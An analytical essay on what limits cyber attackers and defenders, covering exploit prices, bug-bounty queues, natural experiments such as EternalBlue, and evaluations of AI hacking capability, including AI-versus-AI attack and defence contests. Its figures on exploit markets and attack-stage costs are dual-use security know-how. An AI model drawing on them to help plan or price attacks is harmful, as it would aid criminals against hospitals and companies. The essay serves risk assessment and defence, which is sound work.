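The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. On day 100 of Moderna's vaccine timeline, the first trial had been running for less than six weeks. Even if Moderna had completed every step before the final trial in advance, the remaining 144 days would have exceeded the target, so defenders also have to shorten the final trial to meet it.

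Much of the plan is to do work before an outbreak. Health Policy Watch's *Global Pandemic Preparedness Report Reveals Lack of Investment in Therapeutics and Vaccines* reported a target of having two antiviral treatments for each high-risk virus family ready for phase 2 or 3 trials by 2026. Preparation could also shorten later stages. Health agencies could agree on a trial's design and recruit hospitals in advance, and governments could pay factories to keep production lines ready. If earlier research had shown that a strong immune response predicts protection, regulators could accept that response as evidence instead of waiting for infections.

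Progress toward the 100-day goal has been uneven. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) says outbreaks in 2025 exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection, coordination and access. The secretariat, which monitors the mission, considers the goal impossible in many regions, according to Health Policy Watch. A vaccine designed on the first day is of little use to a country that detects the outbreak late or can't obtain doses.

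Even if AI can design vaccines, it may not be able to shorten trials or manufacturing. Results from laboratory research give reason for caution. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. AI could plausibly speed up a trial's administrative work, such as choosing hospitals and preparing the application to the regulator, but the gap between doses and the wait for infections would remain. A factory would still need equipment, ingredients and quality checks.

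### Diseases where design is the constraint

Moderna could work quickly because researchers already had a good idea of what a coronavirus vaccine should contain. They don't have that knowledge for some diseases, such as HIV. They have been looking for an effective HIV vaccine since the 1980s, and spare trial sites and factories can't make up for the lack of a working design.

The constraint can differ even between vaccines for the same disease, such as influenza. Ordinary flu vaccines target particular strains, so manufacturers have to keep updating them. A universal vaccine would also protect against strains that have not yet appeared, but nobody has successfully designed one. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* suggests that, until somebody does, it is more practical to develop ways to quickly produce a vaccine for whichever strain causes a pandemic. Better design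 tools would help most with a universal vaccine, while a vaccine for a new strain would benefit most from faster production.

AI has already made some of this design work easier. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular target in the body. Kaelber says that in 2022 the best methods produced about one protein in 1,000 that attached to its target, and that by 2025, with AI, half of the designs did. At that rate, a team would need to test about two designs to find one that attaches, instead of about 1,000, so a design tool can save laboratory time as well as thinking time. Kaelber acknowledges that the same improvement could help a skilled attacker, but he expects AI biology tools to produce cures before they cause harm. A protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine, because it may be unsafe or have no effect on the disease.

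### What differs from software

A software maker can send a patch to a million computers at almost no additional cost, but vaccinating a million people requires making, transporting and administering a million doses. Automatic updates also let some computer users receive a patch without doing anything, and nobody can receive a vaccine that way. Even if AI made design and trials much faster, manufacture and distribution would therefore limit biological defenders more than they limit software makers.

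Biological defenders have an advantage over software developers in preparing for threats. Drug developers can make a treatment that works against a family of viruses before a dangerous new member appears. Software developers can remove whole classes of flaws in advance, but they can't patch a particular flaw until somebody finds it. Kaelber thinks that AI can't yet invent entirely new viruses, and that the best defence against its misuse is being able to counter known ones. If he is right, an AI system that helps design treatments between outbreaks could be valuable, even though faster design would have saved Moderna only a few days in 2020.

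Researchers can design, manufacture and safety-test a vaccine against a virus that isn't spreading, but they can't measure how many infections it prevents until people are catching the disease. This may be why the mission's target was to have antivirals ready for trials rather than approved.

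## How to find the binding constraint from field data

A software maker, an insurer or a government can rarely run a controlled trial to learn what is holding an attacker or defender back, so it usually has to work from ordinary records such as prices, queues and reports of attacks. Economists who study poor countries have the same difficulty. A poor country often has many problems at once, including bad roads, weak schools, heavy taxes and expensive loans, and its government can fix only a few of them at a time. Growth diagnostics is a method for choosing which to fix first.

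### How growth diagnostics works

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed the method after 15 years in which the same economic reforms had worked very well in some countries and badly in others. In simplified form, they write the benefit of slightly reducing one problem, j, as:

gain = λⱼ + side effects on the other problems

Here λⱼ is the shadow price, the direct gain from a small improvement. The side effects can be negative and are very hard to predict, so the paper advises governments to start with the problem that has the largest λ, where side effects are least likely to cancel the direct gain.

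The worst problem doesn't always have the largest λ. A country might tax foreign borrowing heavily, but removing the tax would do little for growth if companies had nothing worthwhile to spend the money on. Similarly, a software project that is bad at finding flaws would gain little from finding more if it can't repair the ones it already knows about.

Brazil and El Salvador show how to tell such cases apart. Both saved little and had some of the least-schooled workers in Latin America, so a list of their weaknesses would have looked much the same. But in 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was more than 30% after inflation, and it had borrowed so much abroad that lenders later feared it would go bankrupt. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were lending to businesses in neighbouring countries because they had more money than local borrowers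 wanted. When Salvadorans abroad began sending much more money home, investment didn't rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a shortage of savings was holding Brazil back, while El Salvador lacked investments worth making.

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) later suggested ways of thinking about such a diagnosis, rather than a step-by-step procedure. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) restates its four tests. If a resource is the binding constraint, its shadow price should be high, and having more of it should improve the outcome. People should be working to get around the shortage, and those who need the resource least should be doing best.

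The last test is called "camels and hippos". Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's explanation that, of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, many are camels and hardly any are hippopotamuses, which suggests that water limits animal life there.

The table applies the tests to software security.

| Test | Evidence about attackers | Evidence about defenders | Who has the data |
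|---|---|---|---|
| High shadow price | Prices of flaws, exploits and stolen access | Bounties, overtime, experts' fees | Brokers, courts, bounty programmes, employers |
| More of it improves the outcome | Attacks before and after an exploit leaks | Repairs before and after a team gets a new tool | Security companies, public bug trackers |
| People work around the shortage | Stolen passwords used instead of exploits | Machines isolated instead of patched | Incident investigators, insurers, operators |
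| Those who need it least do best | The kinds of crime that are growing | What quick patchers have in common | Police, insurers, companies that scan networks |

### Prices as evidence

In 2026 several software makers changed the bounties they pay for reported vulnerabilities. The code-hosting company GitHub had a growing queue of reports. From 27 July it cut its public bounties by at least half at every severity level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It pays much more than the public rate to researchers it has invited because of their past reports (GitHub, 2026).

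| Severity | Public bounty | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub pays three to four times as much for a flaw reported by somebody it trusts, even though the flaw is equally dangerous whoever reports it. Part of that difference probably reflects the staff time that a reliable report saves, which would mean that checking reports is a tighter constraint for GitHub than finding flaws. But the higher rate also keeps good researchers from taking their work elsewhere, so saved staff time can't explain the whole difference.

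Google made a similar change. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the base reward for a memory flaw in the Chrome browser fell to $500, and researchers said some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. The top reward for an exploit against the security chip in Google's phones rose from $1 million to $1.5 million, and Google now strongly encourages finders to include a patch for most Android flaws. Google was offering less for common findings and more for rare exploits and help with repair. Findings still had value, since Google expected to pay out more in total than its record $17.1 million in 2025.

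The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people to find and repair flaws in open-source software, had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs. It stopped taking new reports because AI had upset the balance between the discovery of flaws and the capacity to repair them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

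Observed prices can differ greatly from shadow prices. Santos and Hani give the example of a country with subsidised electricity and frequent power cuts, where the tariff does not reflect what a factory would pay for reliable power. Volunteer software projects are an extreme case, because they pay their reviewers nothing even though one more hour of expert review may be worth more to them than to any company. An analyst who looked only at prices would conclude that these projects had enough reviewers.

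The high price of phone exploits has led to a dispute about what is scarce for attackers. Vlcek notes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that brokers offer up to $9 million for a chain of exploits that takes over a modern phone without any action by its owner, and concludes that AI has not made discovery cheap. He writes for AISLE, which sells AI for finding and fixing flaws. His argument treats the price of a finished exploit chain as if it were the price of discovering the flaws it uses.

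Comparing the prices of products at different stages would give a better answer. Suppose a broker paid $50,000 for an unproven flaw, $500,000 for a working exploit of that flaw, and $3 million for a reliable chain of three such exploits. The three flaws would account for $150,000, or 5%, of the final price. Turning them into exploits would add 45%, and combining the exploits into a reliable chain would add the other 50%. This comparison would still understate the value of a good flaw, because the broker pays less for an unproven flaw to cover the risk that it is useless.

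*What Is a Bug Worth?* makes the same distinction between products. A government contract pays for continued access to a target even as individual exploits stop working. A ransomware group doesn't care whether access comes from a stolen password, a patched flaw or a zero-day, so the relevant price is the price of access.

Data on actual sale prices are scarce because most known prices are advertised offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks the evidence, with sales documented by courts or governments at the top, and estimates that brokers have usually paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum. At that rate, a broker advertising up to $5 million would usually pay $1.5 million to $3.5 million.

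The price of exploits can also fall without exploits becoming easier to build, if they stop working sooner. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) uses the term "half-day" for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about but that AI is likely to find soon, because so many models are searching that product. Suppose access to a target is worth $100,000 a week to an intelligence agency. The agency would pay up to $5 million for an exploit that lasted 50 weeks but only $1 million for one that lasted ten. The price would fall by 80%, and the agency would need about five exploits a year instead of one.

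Prices in criminal markets are harder to trust, but some of the goods are real. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared several lists of vulnerabilities with Symantec's records of attacks. It found that attackers were using the flaws in exploit kits sold on the black market, even though the stolen card numbers for sale there were bad. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found that attackers had used 93% of the critical vulnerabilities traded in cybercrime markets and 62% of the less serious ones. Advertisements for attack tools are therefore better evidence than the advertisements for bank credentials that Florêncio and Herley had to rely on.

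### Counting the work that is waiting

Backlogs are often easier to observe than prices, and Little's law can turn a backlog into a waiting time:

average waiting time = average backlog / arrival rate

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) illustrates the law with a wine rack that holds 160 bottles on average. Its owner buys 96 bottles a year, so a bottle stays in the rack for 160/96 years on average, or about 20 months. She can work this out without recording when she drank each bottle. The law holds even if items leave in a different order from the one they arrived in, or arrive at irregular intervals.

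The law can also be applied to attackers. In another of their examples, a town has an average of 25 houses for sale and a house takes 120 days to sell, so about 75 houses sell each year. Somebody watching a criminal forum could make the same calculation for advertisements selling access to companies' networks. If 60 are up at any time and each stays up for 15 days, four leave the market each day. The calculation doesn't show how many of those ended in a sale, were withdrawn by the seller or were frauds.

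The simple version assumes that the backlog is roughly stable. Little and Graves show that it is also exact over any period that begins and ends with nothing waiting, like a day at a supermarket, but security teams seldom clear their backlog. When a backlog is growing, the average wait for finished items understates the real wait, because the oldest items may still be waiting. Dividing the present backlog by the number of items finished each week better estimates how long a new arrival will wait, if staff take items in order and keep the same pace.

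Suppose a software maker counts its work at three stages.

| Stage | Arriving per week | Finished per week | Now waiting | Wait for a new item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking reports | 50 | 40 | 400 | 10 weeks |
| Writing repairs | 5 | 5 | 60 | 12 weeks |
| Releasing patches | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 weeks |

Checking has by far the longest queue, and it grows by ten reports a week. Only one checked report in eight is a real flaw, so only five flaws a week reach the developers who write repairs. If the company doubled its checking staff, they could check 80 reports a week until they cleared the backlog, and ten real flaws a week would reach the developers. But if the developers are already at full capacity, they would still finish only five repairs a week, and the extra flaws would wait for repair. In that case, the binding constraint is writing repairs, even though the repair queue is less than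 a sixth as long as the checking queue.

Some of the waiting work may also not be worth doing. If the staff check the most promising reports first, the remaining 400 could be mostly worthless. The company could find out by checking a random sample of 40. If the sample contained one real flaw, the whole backlog would probably contain about ten, which would be two weeks' work for the developers.

Queues can also shrink without anybody working faster. In October 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme because many automated reports were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Apple limited the number of open reports after unchecked AI findings flooded its review queue, raising concerns that genuine reports would be delayed (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI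 Slop Flood*). GitHub now allows newcomers up to four reports while they establish a record. After changes like these, a short queue may mean that the reports are waiting somewhere else. A patch list can also be short because the operator doesn't know what software it runs. For example, an operator that doesn't know it runs PHP will have no PHP patches on its list.

### Workarounds

The cost of a workaround is a minimum estimate of the shadow price, and it is often easier to measure. For example, some companies took their websites offline until they had patched PHP2Shell. If a shop that makes a profit of $8,000 a day stayed offline for two days, getting the patch two days earlier would have been worth $16,000 to it.

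An operator that isolates a hospital scanner from the rest of its network because the manufacturer hasn't approved a patch is also working around a constraint. If it isolates machines that it could patch tomorrow, it may be short of staff. Lists of isolated machines are therefore useful only if they record the reason for isolating each one. Some operators will have isolated machines because a regulator or an insurer required it, and we can learn little about patching from those cases.

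Attackers' workarounds are harder to interpret. Many attackers use stolen passwords, either because exploits are too expensive for them or because passwords are so cheap that they have never needed anything else. Watching what they do when passwords stop working would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose 1,000 companies begin to require a second proof of identity. If the same attackers soon break into those companies with exploits, exploits were available to them all along. If they move on to companies that still rely on passwords, exploits may be scarce, or those companies may just be easier to break into.

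### Who copes well

To apply the camel test to operators, an analyst needs to compare organisations that differ in how much they need the scarce resource. Suppose a survey recorded the share of urgent patches that each of four groups of companies installed within two weeks.

| | Maintenance once a month | Maintenance on any night |
|---|---|---|
| Small technical team | 28% | 65% |
| Large technical team | 32% | 74% |

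A larger team adds four to nine percentage points, while being able to restart machines on any night adds about 40. Permission to restart machines would therefore look like the binding constraint, and AI that did the technical work would help less than one might expect from its skill. But companies that can restart on any night may also have newer systems or spare servers, so the analyst would have to compare companies with similar equipment.

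Among criminals, the test fits the earlier account of bank fraud. If people to move the money are scarce, crimes that need few of them should do well. Ransomware is one of these crimes because its victims pay in cryptocurrency. Its success is weak evidence on its own, since cryptocurrency also made ransoms easier to collect.

The economist Dani Rodrik warns that asking successful organisations what limits them can mislead. A company that patches well may never mention staff shortages because it solved that problem years ago. Hahn is less sure, because an organisation that has adapted to a constraint might still name it, just as a camel in the desert might still name water as its biggest worry. He suggests that one set of constraints may hold back existing firms while another stops new firms from starting. The same may be true of attackers. An established ransomware group might complain about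 victims who refuse to pay, while someone who wants to start one lacks the skill to break in. AI that supplied the skill would do little for the established group but could create new ones, and interviews with existing criminals would not reveal that risk.

### Sudden changes as natural experiments

The most direct test is to see what happens when one resource suddenly becomes plentiful. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how, in 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits belonging to the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, let an outsider run commands on Windows computers through a flaw that the agency had kept secret from Microsoft for more than five years.

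Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the EternalBlue exploit for the same flaw leaked in April, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack in May. Anyone could have studied the patch in March, but the attack came only after a finished exploit was available. This suggests that the criminals were held back more by the lack of an exploit than by not knowing about the flaw. But this is only one case, and the leak came just a month after the patch. Without the leak, the criminals might have built their own exploit by the summer.

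*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes research by Bilge and Dumitras, who used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. Most attackers had clearly been unable to exploit these flaws earlier because they didn't know about them. But somebody had already thought all 18 worth attacking, and the 2025 figures showed that attackers ignore most published flaws.

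A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, which is often untrue for website exploits. According to *Attributing Hacks* (2016), hackers tend to keep an exploit to themselves while there are plenty of vulnerable sites, and sell or publish it once few are left. Less skilled attackers then use it on the remaining sites. Suppose weekly attacks have fallen from 1,000 to 200 when the exploit is published, and then rise to 400. Publication appears to have doubled the attacks, but if they would otherwise have fallen to 100, it quadrupled them.

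A comparison group can help with this. Suppose software makers with early access to an AI model repaired 40 flaws a month before they got it and 100 afterwards, while similar companies without it went from 40 to 60. The estimated effect of the model is:

(100 − 40) − (60 − 40) = 40 repairs a month

Looking only at the companies with access would have given 60. The method, which economists call difference in differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful when a developer chooses who gets early access, because it may choose companies already preparing to do more repairs.

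*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies how Project Glasswing affected attackers. Attackers couldn't use the Mythos Preview model, but they could read about every flaw that the project's partners published. Publishing these flaws might therefore have caused more attacks, while repairing flaws that attackers had not yet found might have prevented some.

The study follows each flaw for a fixed number of days after it becomes public, and records whether anyone published exploit code and whether there was public evidence of an attack. Without a fixed period, a flaw published in May would have longer to attract attackers than one published in September. The study records exploit code and attacks separately because attackers never use much of the code that researchers publish, and often use code that nobody has published. If a release made exploit code much more common and attacks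 stayed the same, a shortage of exploits probably wasn't limiting attacks.

The length of the period can also affect the result. According to the study, attacks on Chinese products are discovered later than attacks on other products but no less often, so a short period would make Chinese products look safer than they are.

Natural experiments can reveal defenders' constraints too. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that software makers release patches sooner when somebody discloses the flaw. Disclosure doesn't give a company more developers, so at least some of the earlier delay must have come from putting other work first. Those companies might have gained less from a tool that wrote patches faster than from giving patching a higher priority.

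### Gaps and biases in the data

Nearly all the evidence about attackers comes from attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose criminals use 100 flaws in noisy mass attacks and spies use another 100 against a few people each. If defenders detect 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the records will contain 80 flaws used by criminals and 10 used by spies. Mass attacks would seem to account for 89% of exploited flaws when the true share is 50%. An analyst would learn a lot about what limits criminals and might wrongly assume the same things limit spies.

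Field data also often lacks precise dates. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites researchers who tracked 138 exploited flaws and noted that the date of the first attack is rarely published, or is given only to the month or quarter. Another group studied 3,164 flaws with public exploit code. The median time until the code appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 days, so an operator that relied on the mean would think it usually had three months to patch.

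Averages hide differences between organisations as well. Suppose an AI tool speeds up technical work at 100 hospitals. Staff time is the constraint at 50 hospitals, and they install 60% more patches. The other 50 are waiting for permission to stop machines and install no more than before. The average gain of 30% is wrong for every hospital. If the analyst had grouped the hospitals by their likely constraint before the study, the results would have shown which ones should buy the tool.

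Much of the evidence that repair is the bottleneck comes from companies that sell help with it, including Qualys and the AI developers. A seller's counts can be useful even when its conclusion isn't, but Qualys's sample may be unrepresentative because it covers only organisations that bought its products.

Statements that go against a seller's interest deserve more weight. d'Antoine runs Margin Research, an offensive security company, and expects human researchers' skills to become more important, which would suit its business. But d'Antoine also thinks a lone hacker can probably no longer make a living from one perfect exploit, which is less convenient to admit. Public bug trackers provide another check. They often record when someone reported a flaw and when a developer fixed it, so an outsider can measure the delays without relying on a seller's summary.

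Mercer-Blackman says in *Constraints to growth* that development banks seldom get clear priorities from growth diagnostics, because they can show almost any problem to be a major constraint in some context. Similarly, someone trying to prove that a company lacks staff to write patches will probably find tired developers and a long queue, even if staffing isn't the binding constraint.

Analysts can avoid this by testing every candidate in the same way, since a constraint binds only in relation to the others. Santos and Hani do so for Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico. Schooling was an obvious candidate there, because workers had on average 2.2 fewer years of it than workers elsewhere in the country. But they also earned 35.8% less than other Mexicans with the same schooling and experience, so something besides schooling was keeping their incomes down.

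It also helps to test the diagnosis with a prediction that could fail. If a hospital installs patches late because it has to wait for permission to stop machines, hiring two more administrators should make almost no difference to when patches go in. If patches start going in a week earlier after the hires, the diagnosis was wrong.

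## How to build both sides' constraints into a capability assessment

An AI developer could make the same kind of diagnosis before it releases a model. The nearest existing procedure comes from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much an AI system cuts the cost of each stage of an attack, because defenders can't tell from a high score on a hacking test what to do about it.

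### Google DeepMind's framework

The first of the procedure's four stages is to choose which attacks to study. The researchers picked seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to misuse AI in cyberattacks and from other incident records. They favoured types that are common, do serious damage and would probably benefit from AI.

The second stage is to find the expensive parts of those attacks. The researchers used Mandiant's incident data and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need without AI, and what else the attacker would have to buy. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for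 at least 10% of the total cost. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to their averages.

| Phase | Average share of the cost | Most an attacker could gain if the phase became free |
|---|---|---|
| Building the attack tools | 36% | 1.56 times |
| Studying the target | 19% | 1.24 times |
| Stealing, spying or destroying | 18% | 1.21 times |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | 1.11 times |
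| Delivering the attack | 8% | 1.09 times |
| Controlling the hijacked machines | 6% | 1.07 times |
| Installing software on them | 3% | 1.03 times |

A 10% cost share is a low threshold for a bottleneck. With seven phases, the average share is 14%, so a phase can cost less than average and still qualify. Cost shares can also miss a resource that is cheap but scarce, which may be true of money mules in bank fraud.

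In the third stage, the researchers chose tests for the expensive phases. They used 50 hacking challenges that the security firm Pattern Labs had kept private, so models could not have seen the answers in training. The fourth stage is to run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers an attacker's costs. The published results are mostly success rates, though, and a model that solves 40% of the tasks in a phase doesn't necessarily cut that phase's cost by 40%.

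Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. That score is now dated, since about a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of a different set of expert-level exercises from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The breakdown of Gemini's results by type of task is still useful. Gemini succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, so an assessor who tested only exploitation would have missed what it did best.

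The framework helps defenders decide where to make attacks harder, but it has no matching analysis of defenders' own work. It does not include, for example, a survey of how many days hospital administrators spend finding the machines that need a patch, testing it and waiting for permission to restart servers.

### What a two-sided version needs

A two-sided assessment would start by naming an attacker and a defender that attacker might target, such as a ransomware group and a hospital. Developers are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability as "material uplift" for a "moderately skilled actor". The company planned to measure uplift in controlled trials but did not say how much would count as material. It also named no defender, so nobody could tell whether the model might help defenders more than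 attackers.

The assessor would then list each party's stages of work, including those that take no technical skill. *Asymmetry by Design* gives developers parallel lists of offensive and defensive skills to test, which are a good source of test tasks. But a stage map built from a list of skills would leave out waiting for a clinic to agree to a restart or for a ransomware victim to pay, because waiting is not a skill.

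The assessor next uses the field tests for constraints to estimate which stage is binding, and states how uncertain that estimate is. For example, an assessor might think there is a 60% chance that staff time limits a hospital's patching and a 40% chance that permission does. The assessment should then give the expected gain for each case separately, because the hospital can find out which case applies to it.

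Each side also needs an outcome measure close to what it wants, because counting finished work can mislead. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, points out that unrepaired flaws are not a random sample, because teams do the easier repairs first and put off those that would require redesigning the software. Suppose a team has 100 known flaws, 70 of them easy to repair. An AI system that repairs the easy ones twice as fast would double the weekly count of repairs for a while but leave the other 30 unrepaired. Tracking the same 100 flaws for a year would reveal this.

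### Giving away one stage

The most direct way to identify a constraint is to give people the output of one stage and measure how much more work they finish. Suppose 80 developers, in four equal groups, each spend a week on a copy of a program with 30 hidden flaws. The outcome is the number of flaws each developer repairs without breaking anything.

| What the developer receives | Flaws repaired, on average |
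|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| A correct list of all 30 flaws | 6 |
| A tested patch for every flaw the developer finds | 9 |
| Both | 25 |

These invented results would show that repair limits the developers more than finding does. No system that only finds flaws can do better than a complete and correct list, so even a perfect discovery score would raise these developers' output only from 5 to 6. That limit would also apply to next year's models unless something else about the developers' work changed. The last row shows one such change. When patches are supplied, the list adds 16 repairs instead of one.

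Real AI reports contain errors that waste developers' time, so a fifth group should receive the model's actual reports. This group might repair fewer flaws than the group that received nothing.

To find what limits attackers, researchers could hire penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' permission, and give some of them a working exploit or a valid password before they attack a practice network. If the testers with the exploit steal the target files no more often than the others, a lack of exploits was not what held the testers back. This kind of experiment can't test the later stages of a crime, such as getting a victim to pay.

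An experiment reveals little if participants can't finish the task, as the 2025 trial with laboratory novices showed. A crossover design, in which everyone works under both conditions, can provide more information from each participant. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes such a trial for patching, with a target of 60 freelance programmers who repair vulnerabilities under time pressure with and without AI. The researchers chose general programmers over security experts because many people who write patches have no security training. The trial covers only patching, so it can measure how much AI helps with that stage but not whether that stage is what limits a defender.

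### Trials with both sides present

Most tests of attacking skill use undefended targets, but the 2025 contest in *Cybersecurity AI* included defenders. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so the contest produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense.

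| Result | Teams, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 (28%) |
| Detected a flaw in their own machine | 28 (61%) |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 (54%) |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 (24%) |
| Did that and also kept the opponent out | 7 (15%) |

The table, read as a sequence of stages, suggests that the defenders' main constraint was patching flaws without disrupting their services. Nearly every team that detected a flaw patched one, but fewer than half of the teams that patched kept their services running. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Making changes more carefully would have helped them more than getting better at finding flaws.

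Each defending agent had full control of its machine from the start and, unlike most operators, needed nobody's permission. An assessor could add a rule that a defender must wait five minutes for approval before restarting a service. The assessor could then run the matches with the new model on the attacking side only, the defending side only, both sides and neither. The four results would show how much the model helps each side, both when the opponent has it and when the opponent doesn't.

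Another paper called *Cybersecurity AI*, from 2026, comes close to this. Its agents played similar matches, and the researchers gave strategic guidance, based on a map of possible attack routes, to a team's attacker, its defender or both. They concluded that guiding only the attacker could not make up for an unguided defence. Since a team's result depends on both agents, this is evidence about which of them needed the help, but it doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders in general gain more.

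### Risk models that change one factor at a time

Nobody can recruit a spy agency for a trial, so for some attackers an assessor has to rely on a model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, covering attackers from amateur phishers to the most capable states. Each multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

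For one model, about ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts estimated how the factors would change as AI solved harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model simulate the experts. They then divided credit for the total increase in harm among the factors, in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's increase. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, harm would triple, and the two factors would get 63% and 37% of the credit. None of the four factors dominated across the nine models.

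The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step, because the attacker must get through all of them. Suppose an attack has three steps, with chances of 90%, 20% and 50%, so that 9% of attempts succeed. Overall success would rise to 10% if the first step became certain, 45% if the second did, and 18% if the third did. AI can therefore add the most at the step where attackers now fail most often, however well it scores on the others.

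But a formula that only multiplies can't represent a capacity limit, because doubling the number of break-ins always doubles the harm. Suppose the group makes 400 attempts a year, of which 36 succeed, and has enough staff to extort 40 victims. If AI made the second step certain, 180 attempts would succeed, and the formula would predict five times the harm. But the group could still extort only 40 companies, 11% more than before. An assessor could fix this by replacing the number of successful attempts with either that number or the number of victims the group can handle, whichever is smaller. Varying each number in turn would then show which one is binding.

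Murray and colleagues left new defences out of these models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They note that others could add them, and they advise against basing decisions on the models' exact figures.

Developers' own assessments are similarly one-sided, even when the developers ask the right question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists an "erosion of the defensive equilibrium" as one of its two cyber concerns, and gives its lowest risk rating only to models that don't materially shift the balance between offence and defence. The developer tested for such a shift with 50 offensive challenges, which could reveal one only if defenders gained nothing from the same skills.

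*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) assesses defence more fully. It combines an attack benchmark of 32 simulated environments with a game in which one AI repeatedly attacks a system and another strengthens it. The game tests whether AI can do the technical work of defence, but not whether that work would interrupt services to patients or customers in a real system.

### One score read for five parties

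Suppose a new model finds 60% of the flaws in a set of test programs, up from 30% for its predecessor, and is otherwise no better. Suppose also that each party looking for flaws now finds them twice as fast. If finding flaws is a party's binding constraint and its later stages can handle the extra flaws, its output doubles. Otherwise, its output stays the same. The percentages in the table are illustrative judgements, and the evidence supports their order much better than their exact size.

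| Party | Outcome to count | Likely constraint | Chance that finding is binding | What would change the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware group | Ransoms collected | Skilled people to exploit break-ins | 10% | AI that handles victims after the break-in |
| State agency | Chosen targets it can spy on | Reliable exploits | 25% | AI that turns flaws into reliable exploits |
| Browser maker | Flaws repaired on users' machines | Finding, at least until recently | 60% | A growing queue of repairs |
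| Volunteer project | Repairs released | Time to check and repair | 5% | Paid reviewers |
| Hospital | Days its machines spend exposed | Permission to stop machines | 0% | Equipment that can update without stopping |

The evidence on the ransomware group is fairly good. Such groups can buy access or use published exploits, and the PaperCut attacker broke into far more servers than it followed up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* adds that internal records from the Conti ransomware group list vacancies requiring considerable knowledge and training, which suggests the group was short of skilled staff. The model would help such a group mostly indirectly, because defenders who use it will publish more flaws for criminals to study.

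The state agency's row is the least certain, and different states probably belong in different rows. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how China channels newly discovered vulnerabilities to the government, which can keep some for its own operations. An agency with that supply may gain little from finding more flaws in general. But IAPS also expects that states with enough computing power will search the particular software a target uses whenever they need to. If an agency wants to read one person's messages but knows of no flaw in that person's phone, a better search could determine whether it succeeds.

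The browser maker gets the highest figure because of what happened at Mozilla and other large companies in 2026. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk compared the 13 technology organisations known to have early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese companies that could not use it. The organisations with access published more than twice as many vulnerabilities as they otherwise would have, about 36 more each per month. They also repaired reports from the Zero Day Initiative as fast as before, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. If repair had been the constraint, the extra findings should have slowed it. But Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, while the increase in publication was only about 470 flaws a month. Many of the flaws found may therefore still be unpublished, and the next improvement in finding could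 help these companies less than the last one did.

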